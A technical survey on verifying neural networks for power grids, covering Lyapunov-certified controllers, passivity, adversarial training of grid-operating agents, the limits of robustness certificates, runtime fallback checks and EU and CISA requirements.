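For the toy controller without network error, V = e² satisfies the condition with κ = 0.19 when K = 0.15, because each step multiplies V by 0.81. When K = 3.075, V grows by about 10% per step, so the proof correctly fails. The network error d weakens the result even for K = 0.15. A deviation of 0.05 can grow to 0.055, and V is certain to fall only while the deviation is larger than 0.1. The proof therefore guarantees only that the flow settles within ±0.1 of the target.

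To check the conditions, a verifier treats the controller, the model of the system and V as one large function:

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + distance by which x′ leaves the box}

If x is outside the region, the first term is zero or negative. If x is inside and meets both conditions, the second term is zero. The proof succeeds if g is at most zero over the whole box, and α,β-CROWN checks bounds of this kind. For these problems, it splits the ranges of the state variables instead of the neurons.

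Restricting the conditions to V < ρ matters a lot in practice. An earlier formulation required V to fall throughout the box, and *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) reports that a gradient search could always find violations of that requirement.

### Training for a Lyapunov proof

Shi and colleagues believe they were the first to apply certified training to this problem. They train the controller and V together to lower the upper bound on g. This bound is extremely loose over the whole box, so they divide the box into tens of thousands of smaller ones. Whenever training cannot bring the bound for a small box down to zero, the program halves that box along the variable whose split lowers the loss most. Another term in the loss keeps the region of attraction large, because otherwise training could satisfy every condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

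The table shows four of their systems. The last column divides the volume of the certified region by the volume of the box.

| System | State variables | Small boxes at the end of training | Training time | Verification time | Certified share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 69,000 | 1.7 minutes | 1.8 seconds | 88% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 3.8 million | 49 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 8% |
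| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 29 million | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds | 1.0% |
| The same quadrotor, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 20 million | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.1% |

The previous best method, which trained on individual counterexamples, needed 1.1 hours to verify the six-variable quadrotor and 8.9 hours for the eight-variable version. Its certified regions were 16 and 164 times smaller. Much of the speedup comes from giving the verifier the small boxes from training. Without them, verification of the eight-variable version had not finished after 12 hours.

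The low shares for the quadrotor understate how wide the region is, because a region that spans nearly half of each variable's range fills only about 1% of a six-dimensional box. Still, the proof for eight variables needed about 2.7 billion cases, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only systems with few variables.

VNN-COMP 2026 used a quadrotor controller produced by this method as a benchmark. In each of the 80 instances, a verifier must determine whether the conditions hold between two values of V. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80, proving that the conditions hold in 68 and finding counterexamples in the other 12. NNV found 9 counterexamples and PyRAT found 8, but neither proved that the conditions hold in any instance. The designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to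 that approximation and may not hold for the quadrotor itself.

Transmission grids are far larger. Su and Zhao's 500-bus model has 51 conventional generators. Describing each with only a rotor angle and a speed gives 102 state variables, and halving the range of every variable once would divide the state space into about 5 × 10³⁰ boxes. A verifier would not need to split every range, but methods that cover the state space with boxes are unlikely to work on a grid this large without some way of dividing it into parts.

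### Controllers that are stable by design

A controller's structure can sometimes guarantee stability without a search through boxes, as in frequency control. When a power plant trips, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Batteries, wind farms and solar plants can respond through their inverters. The usual rule, linear droop, changes their power in proportion to the frequency deviation, but inverters can follow almost any curve, so a neural network might learn a better one.

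In a simple model, each generator i has a damping coefficient Dᵢ and a frequency deviation ωᵢ, and its controller withdraws power uᵢ(ωᵢ). Let V be the kinetic energy of the deviations plus the energy that the angle differences store in the lines. Energy swings back and forth between the two parts, and these exchanges cancel in the sum:

rate of change of V = −Σ ωᵢ · (Dᵢωᵢ + uᵢ(ωᵢ))

V therefore never rises if uᵢ always has the same sign as ωᵢ. After losing a plant, the grid settles at a frequency slightly below nominal, so the proof must be written in terms of deviations from this new value. The same argument then works if uᵢ is an increasing function.

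This proof holds for neural networks of any size and any layout of the lines, provided that the grid has a steady state with moderate angle differences. But the model assumes lines without losses, constant voltages, loads that stay constant during the swing, and controllers that react instantly. When the lines have losses, the exchanges no longer cancel exactly, so the proof requires extra conditions.

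Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, used a Lyapunov function to design the structure of their networks so that the nonlinear generator dynamics stay stable whatever weights training produces. They trained the networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Each controller needs only local information, and in their tests the controllers outperformed the best linear droop control.

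*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) gives a way to build increasing networks from ReLUs. Its controllers act on an accumulated signal s instead of the frequency itself, and their output must increase with s and pass through zero. For positive s, one such function is

u(s) = 2 · ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 0.1)

The function has a slope of 2 up to s = 0.1 and a slope of 1 beyond. Adding −1.5 · ReLU(s − 0.2) would make the slope negative beyond 0.2 and void the guarantee. Each running total of the weights must therefore be positive, which the paper describes as not trivial to enforce during training. One remedy is to have gradient descent choose the logarithm of each slope, which keeps every slope positive, and then calculate the weights from the slopes.

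### Controllers that act in steps

A controller that acts in steps needs more than an increasing curve to be stable. The toy rule with K = 3.075 increases with e and passes through zero, but it diverges because each correction overshoots by more than the original deviation. In the toy grid, K has to lie between 0 and 3 for the rule to converge.

In distribution grids, inverters control voltage by repeatedly adjusting their reactive power based on the voltage they measure. A change at one bus also affects the voltage at others, so these adjustments can become unstable. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) keeps them stable by building a limit on the Lipschitz constant into each controller. The controllers use only local measurements, because most distribution grids have no real-time communication between buses. In the paper's case studies, they performed better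 than both linear controllers and networks without the stability limit. A safe limit depends on how strongly reactive power affects voltage, so switching a feeder to a different layout can make the limit invalid.

Other methods include the stability condition in training. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) separates a frequency controller's activation functions from its weights and replaces each activation function in the proof with an inequality. For a ReLU with input v and output w, for example, w · (v − w) is never negative. The proof then covers every function that satisfies the inequality, so it is easier to compute but may reject stable controllers. Training alternates between parts of the problem until the network imitates its teacher and meets the Lyapunov condition.

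*Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) instead presents a method that learns an energy-like property of the grid from data. The method does not need exact equations, but the learned property must be proved to hold before it can support a guarantee.

### Several controllers on one grid

Controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose two batteries at bus 2 both react to the flow on line 1-2 with K = 2. Either battery alone multiplies a deviation by −1/3. If both react, the correction is twice as large and the factor is −5/3, so the flow diverges. Each controller could still have a valid stability proof, because each proof would cover only the case where the rest of the grid does not react.

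Engineers can check passivity one device at a time. Roughly, a device is passive if it never returns more energy to the grid than it has taken in, measured from its normal operating point. Connecting passive devices in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a passive system, so a grid of them is stable under mild conditions. The increasing frequency controllers described above are passive when they react instantly, because the product of uᵢ and ωᵢ is never negative. The two batteries act in steps, so they are not passive.

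According to *Passivity Shaping over Frequency Bands* (2026), the German regulator has recommended requiring all new grid-connected equipment to be passive over the relevant frequency range, and ENTSO-E's technical guidance contains a similar recommendation for power plants. Because converters cannot be passive at every frequency, the paper presents a method that uses gradients to tune controllers to be as passive as possible over chosen ranges. The method works for any controller with differentiable parameters, which would include most neural networks.

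Conventional generators can also lack passivity. *Passivity Control for Synchronous Machine Systems* (2026) cites a finding that a generator's power controls can make it lose passivity below about 10 Hz. In *State-Feedback Passivity Control for Synchronous Machine Systems*, Khodabakhshloo, Ratnam and Petersen (2026) report that existing conditions fail under heavy loading and weak damping. In their examples, these conditions certify a machine only up to a fraction of its rated current. Adding a battery with their controller restores passivity at the rated operating point. For one type of converter control, *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) finds that a higher power setpoint tends to reduce passivity. These local guarantees are therefore hardest to obtain when the grid is heavily loaded, which is when an operator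 would most want them.

### Reinforcement-learning agents for grid operation

Researchers have made agents that operate a whole transmission grid more robust mainly through testing and adversarial training, without proving that the agents are robust. Much of the early work used Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which an agent switches lines, reconnects equipment within substations and adjusts generators in a simulated grid.

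In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), Omnes, Marot and Donnot of RTE, the French transmission grid operator, added an opponent to a power grid simulator. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for four hours, preferring lines carrying more than usual. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and finishing a scenario scores 80, three agents from a competition that included this opponent scored 64 to 74 without attacks and 45 to 61 with them. A strong agent from a competition without the opponent fell from 58 to 19 when attacked. Omnes and colleagues caution that one such agent is too few for a firm conclusion.

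They also simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step and counted the resulting overloads. One agent was clearly better prepared for these losses than the others. Another had the second-best score under attack but was hardly better by this measure than a simple baseline agent, so a good competition score did not reliably indicate N-1 security.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a much more dangerous opponent in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. It learned which lines to disconnect and could attack every 50 steps, or about every four hours. The winner of one competition survived all 864 steps (three days) without attacks, but an average of only 7 steps under attack. The researchers then retrained the winner of another competition against different opponents on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. The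 table shows how many steps it survived on average.

| Opponent in training | No attacks | Random outages | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random outages | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned attacks | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against learned attacks increased survival from less than four hours to nearly 28, and the agent also managed the grid better when there were no attacks. Training with random outages gave no protection against learned attacks, so an opponent that nobody has tried could also defeat the best agent in the table. The test excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout, so it measured the agent's performance only where a good response was possible.

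Since then, researchers have come closer to proofs for small control systems, such as the quadrotor, than for L2RPN agents. Ladner and colleagues also cite Wendl and others (2026), who use sets of inputs in reinforcement learning to train verifiably robust agents. L2RPN agents are harder to verify because their actions are discrete, each step involves a power flow calculation, and the 59-line grid has about 2 × 10²¹ possible topologies.

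With a fixed load profile, one could in principle test an agent against every move of RTE's opponent. The opponent can attack any of ten lines at any of the 288 five-minute steps in a day, which gives about 2,880 possible attacks, few enough to simulate. But at one attack a day, a week allows about 10²⁴ combinations, and each new load profile would need its own set of simulations.

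## Using certificates in grid operation

Certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly, so calculating it requires knowing the right label for each input. Developers can calculate it before deployment because they know the right labels for simulated test cases. Operators can't calculate it for a live input. When a control-room computer receives flows of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, a verifier can certify the label "secure", but nobody knows yet whether that label is right.

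### Certified and wrong

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. Papers usually call that input an adversarial example, but Cullen and colleagues object that this is true only if the original label is right. If the network has already made a mistake, the different label may be the correct one, and the certificate then guarantees that the mistake persists throughout the radius.

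Suppose the toy grid's true flows are 1.02 and 0.6, so line 1-2 is slightly overloaded, and the meter on that line reads 0.15 too low. The network receives (0.87, 0.6), computes a score of 0.26 and returns "secure". The label is wrong, but it has a valid certificate at ε = 0.1 because the score stays positive until x₁ reaches 1.0, which is 0.13 away.

The meter error in this example is larger than ε. If the meter had read only 0.1 too low, the network would have received 0.92, which is 0.08 from the boundary, and the verifier would not have issued a certificate. Whenever the received readings have a certificate of radius ε, an error of at most ε cannot have changed the label, because the true readings lie inside the certified set.

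Cullen and colleagues object to how people use certificates, not to the validity of the proofs. If the readings are within ε of the truth, a certificate shows that the network gives the same label, right or wrong, as it would with perfect meters. They accept that the label stays constant if one knows that an attacker can't exceed the certified radius. But they worry that an operator can't learn this from the certificate, and that the word "guarantee" may persuade people to neglect other protection. They agree in principle that even partial protection is an improvement, but still expect the result to be "security theatre" in many cases. The warning seems fair when applied to vendors' marketing, but is less of a problem for a grid operator that already has separate checks on its data and keeps them.

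### Certificates far from the training data

An input can also be wrong in ways other than a small change. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, proved that ReLU classifiers can be easy to certify far from their training data. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region where no ReLU switches any more and the network is a single linear formula. There, the leading class's advantage nearly always grows in proportion to the distance. The certified radius can grow with it, as long as the perturbation set stays inside the region.

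The toy network shows the same effect. Suppose a technician reconnects the instrument transformers at bus 1 backwards, so both readings change sign. An overloaded grid with flows of 1.1 and 0.9 then appears as (−1.1, −0.9). Both ReLUs return zero, the score is 1, and the network returns "secure" with a certified radius of 0.6, three times the radius at the normal operating point. If the readings were ten times larger, the radius would be 1.5, and at a hundred times it would be 10.5.

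Franco and colleagues note that images rarely get this far from the training data because pixel values have fixed limits. Grid measurements have no such limits unless someone imposes them.

Their experiments with less extreme inputs gave mixed results. They trained classifiers on German traffic signs and compared the certified radii of these signs with those of unrelated photographs from CIFAR-10. For a network with extra training to lower its confidence on unrelated pictures, the photograph had the larger radius in about 81% of comparisons, while standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which use the network's confidence or internal values, told the two apart about 98% of the time or better. Neither method worked well for networks without the extra training. The traffic sign had the larger radius in 55% to 60% of comparisons, and the standard detectors were right in 54% to 74%.

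### Refusing, ranking and comparing

Cullen and colleagues regard a missing certificate as the only reliable signal an operator gets from certification. Whatever the reason it is missing, the operator can reject the neural network's answer and run the conventional calculation.

On familiar inputs, refusal removes a much larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. When Franco and colleagues rejected traffic-sign images whose certified radius was below a small threshold, they removed about 75% of the misclassified images and about 11% of the correctly classified ones. In their example, correct answers fell from about 90% of all images to 80%, and wrong answers from 8% to 2%. The share of wrong answers among accepted images therefore fell from about one in 12 to one in 41. They chose the threshold from curves for the same test images, so one chosen in advance might do somewhat worse.

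The benefit shrinks as inputs differ more from the training data. For their adversarially trained network, a correctly classified image had a larger certified radius than a misclassified one in 88% of comparisons. This fell to 77% after the images were randomly rotated. It fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance, after random rescaling, which reduced accuracy to 39%. The certificates therefore barely distinguished right from wrong answers when the network was making many more mistakes.

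Simulating the refused cases may also remove most of the speed advantage. Su and Zhao certified 36.2% of random operating points on their 500-bus grid. If a stability simulation takes 10 seconds, simulating 1,000 cases takes 10,000 seconds. Verifying them all at 0.196 seconds each and simulating the 638 refused cases takes about 6,600 seconds, only about a third less. The real saving would be smaller, since some certificates were for the label "unstable", and an operator would probably want to simulate those cases too.

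Operators could also rank cases by certified radius and examine those with the smallest radii first. Cullen and colleagues point out that no theorem supports this ranking, and it can fail badly, as the reversed meters show. But a bad ranking does little harm if it only decides the order of work.

Operators also need context to interpret a radius. On the toy grid, a radius of 0.2 is 20 times the typical meter error of 0.01, but losing line 2-3 also changes both readings by 0.2.

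Using certificates to compare networks before deployment is easier to justify, because developers have labelled cases and can check correctness and stability together. The ISO/IEC draft standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022) describes stability as useful for such comparisons even when nobody knows how regular the correct answers should be.

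Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who learns that the radius at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2 knows that smaller changes will fail. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### Checks around the network

A certificate depends on assumptions about the input, the grid and the neural network, so an operator needs to check those assumptions separately while the neural network is running. The times in the table are rough estimates for a neural network with a few hundred inputs.

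| Check | What triggers it | Added time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | a value outside the range covered by training and proof | microseconds | unusual combinations of normal values |
| Consistent measurements | a residual above the alarm level, or an old time stamp | almost none if state estimation runs anyway | consistent false data, errors that meters share |
| Topology | recorded switch positions that differ from those in the proof | microseconds, plus about 0.2 seconds for a new certificate | wrong records, changed settings inside power plants |
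| Power flow on the output | a violated limit, or a solver that does not converge | one power flow calculation | wrong loads or model data, most kinds of instability |
| Fallback | any failed check, a missing certificate or a missed deadline | a full conventional calculation, or minutes for an operator | whatever the conventional model leaves out |

A range check would catch the reversed meters, because bus 1 has only a generator and power never flows into it. It would be less useful after the loss of line 1-2, when the readings are (0, 1.4), because each value could be within its range if the training data included overloads. Checking the two values together would reveal the problem, since 2x₁ − x₂ equals the load at bus 2 when the grid is intact, and here it would be −1.4.

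With hundreds of inputs, engineers can't write down every such relation. Franco and colleagues recommend combining certificates with a detector that learns what normal inputs look like. One detector they tested uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the training data while allowing for correlations. For 472 inputs, this takes about 220,000 multiplications, which a computer can do in well under a millisecond. But detectors also miss many abnormal inputs. For the adversarially trained traffic-sign network, this detector was the best of those tested at rejecting CIFAR-10 photographs, but it still accepted 75% of them when set to accept 95% of the signs.

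The main drawback of the residual test is false alarms. At the toy grid's false alarm rate of about 1%, a program that runs every five minutes would fall back unnecessarily about three times a day. Raising the alarm level from 0.045 to 0.067 would reduce this to about once every five weeks, but the proof would then have to cover larger mismatches. The lowest score of the three-meter network at ε = 0.15 would fall from 0.055 to 0.033, which is still positive. Late data need a separate check of the time stamps.

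The topology check is easy to program but may fail often. With as much manual switching as on the morning of the Iberian blackout, a neural network certified for one topology would be unusable much of the time. A neural network that takes switch positions as inputs needs only a new certificate when the topology changes. The check should compare everything that enters the grid model, including lines, shunt reactors and transformer settings.

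The amount of computation an output test needs depends on what the network predicts. A power flow calculation is enough to test a dispatch against its static limits, and it takes far less time than solving the optimal power flow problem.

### Capacity for the fallback

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises operators to set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI. That system needs enough capacity to handle every case crossing the threshold at once. Suppose a program screens 1,000 scenarios every five minutes and a conventional simulation takes 10 seconds per scenario. One computer can simulate 30 scenarios in five minutes, which is enough if 3% of the 1,000 cross the threshold. If a storm pushes the inputs of all 1,000 out of range,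 the operator needs 34 computers or has to leave most scenarios unexamined.

This capacity includes staff, and CISA warns that those who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually. It also warns that false alarms add to their workload and can lead to further mistakes. In later guidance on operating during a conflict, CISA tells utilities to practise switching to manual operation. According to POWER magazine, CISA also points out in this guidance that utilities may need licensing servers to restore their systems. A commercial optimisation solver could depend on such a server, so the fallback might not start if the operator has cut its outside connections.

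A person can't step in when a controller acts within a fraction of a second, so the fallback has to be automatic, for example a return to linear droop in an inverter. CISA advises caution with AI that controls equipment directly, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. It recommends keeping a human in the loop, which is possible for a dispatch program but not for fast frequency control.

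### When an exact check is enough

A certificate adds little if a program can test every answer quickly and exactly, as it can for a single dispatch. The test can also allow for errors in the load data. In the DC model of the toy grid, if each of the two loads may be off by up to 0.1, the flow on line 1-2 may also be off by up to 0.1. Any dispatch with a calculated flow of at most 0.9 therefore keeps the line within its rating despite these errors, however the network produced it. With a worst-case guarantee that the network stays within the limits over the whole load range, however, the operator knows before deployment that this test will not force a fallback.

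Security labels are harder to test. Operators can confirm an "insecure" label with one power flow calculation if the network also names the outage that causes the overload. A "secure" label means that every outage is harmless, so to test it they must simulate all of them, which is the work the network was supposed to save. A certificate can't replace that work, but it removes small input errors as a reason to distrust the label.

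An exact test of a security label also covers only one operating point. Simulating the measured point and certifying the network's label for the surrounding square doesn't show that the grid is secure throughout the square, because the grid's true label can change where the network's does not. On the hot day described earlier, a simulation at a flow of 0.8 would correctly show no overload, but the certified square includes flows above the reduced rating of 0.89.

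Some neural network outputs cannot be fully checked. For a state estimator on a feeder with a single sensor, a bound on the effect of measurement errors is useful because no later calculation reveals the true voltages. Fast controllers also need proofs in advance, because there is no time to test each action before it takes effect.

### What the law and standards require

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, and they must address threats such as adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not require a robustness certificate, though a provider could submit one as evidence.

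These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for the category that includes electricity supply is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

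The amendment also narrows the meaning of a safety component. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that serves only to optimise performance or automate work does not count. An OPF proxy whose declared purpose is cheaper dispatch might therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though its errors can overload lines.

Security classifiers are a borderline case for the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, counts anomaly detection as high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It excludes demand forecasts, outage warnings that are only one of several precautions, and forecasts of grid imbalances, although the Commission acknowledges that a fault in imbalance forecasts can affect grid stability. It also excludes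 anomaly detection in grid data that a human operator then checks, which is hard to distinguish from the high-risk example. There is a good argument that a classifier is a safety component if it removes scenarios from further study. But a provider could argue that an operator with independent checks and a complete fallback does not depend on the classifier. Good run-time protection might therefore take the classifier out of the high-risk category.

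ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the standard that deals most directly with certificates. It explains how developers can use formal methods, which include verifiers, from design through operation. Developers define the system and the requirement mathematically, then obtain a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard treats such proofs as a complement to statistical tests and says they may not scale to large systems.

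The 2022 draft distinguishes stability, which means ignoring noise, from sensitivity, which means responding to informative changes. This distinction suits a security classifier, since its label should stay the same despite a meter error but change when the grid becomes insecure. The draft says that developers "shall" express a stability property, but only if they want to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs. Like other international standards, this one is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

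CISA's guidance is voluntary too. It notes that current AI standards mostly address office IT and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. It recommends testing first on separate test equipment, then in realistic trials with real hardware, before production. For operation, it recommends logging all inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds and updating threat models to include adversarial inputs. Its advice on testing and oversight does not call for robustness certificates.

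Operators need to know how often a classifier gives false positives and false negatives, and how the number of false positives compares with the number of real events. If one scenario in 1,000 is insecure and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the secure ones, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. A certificate can't provide these rates, because calculating them requires scenarios already known to be secure or insecure.
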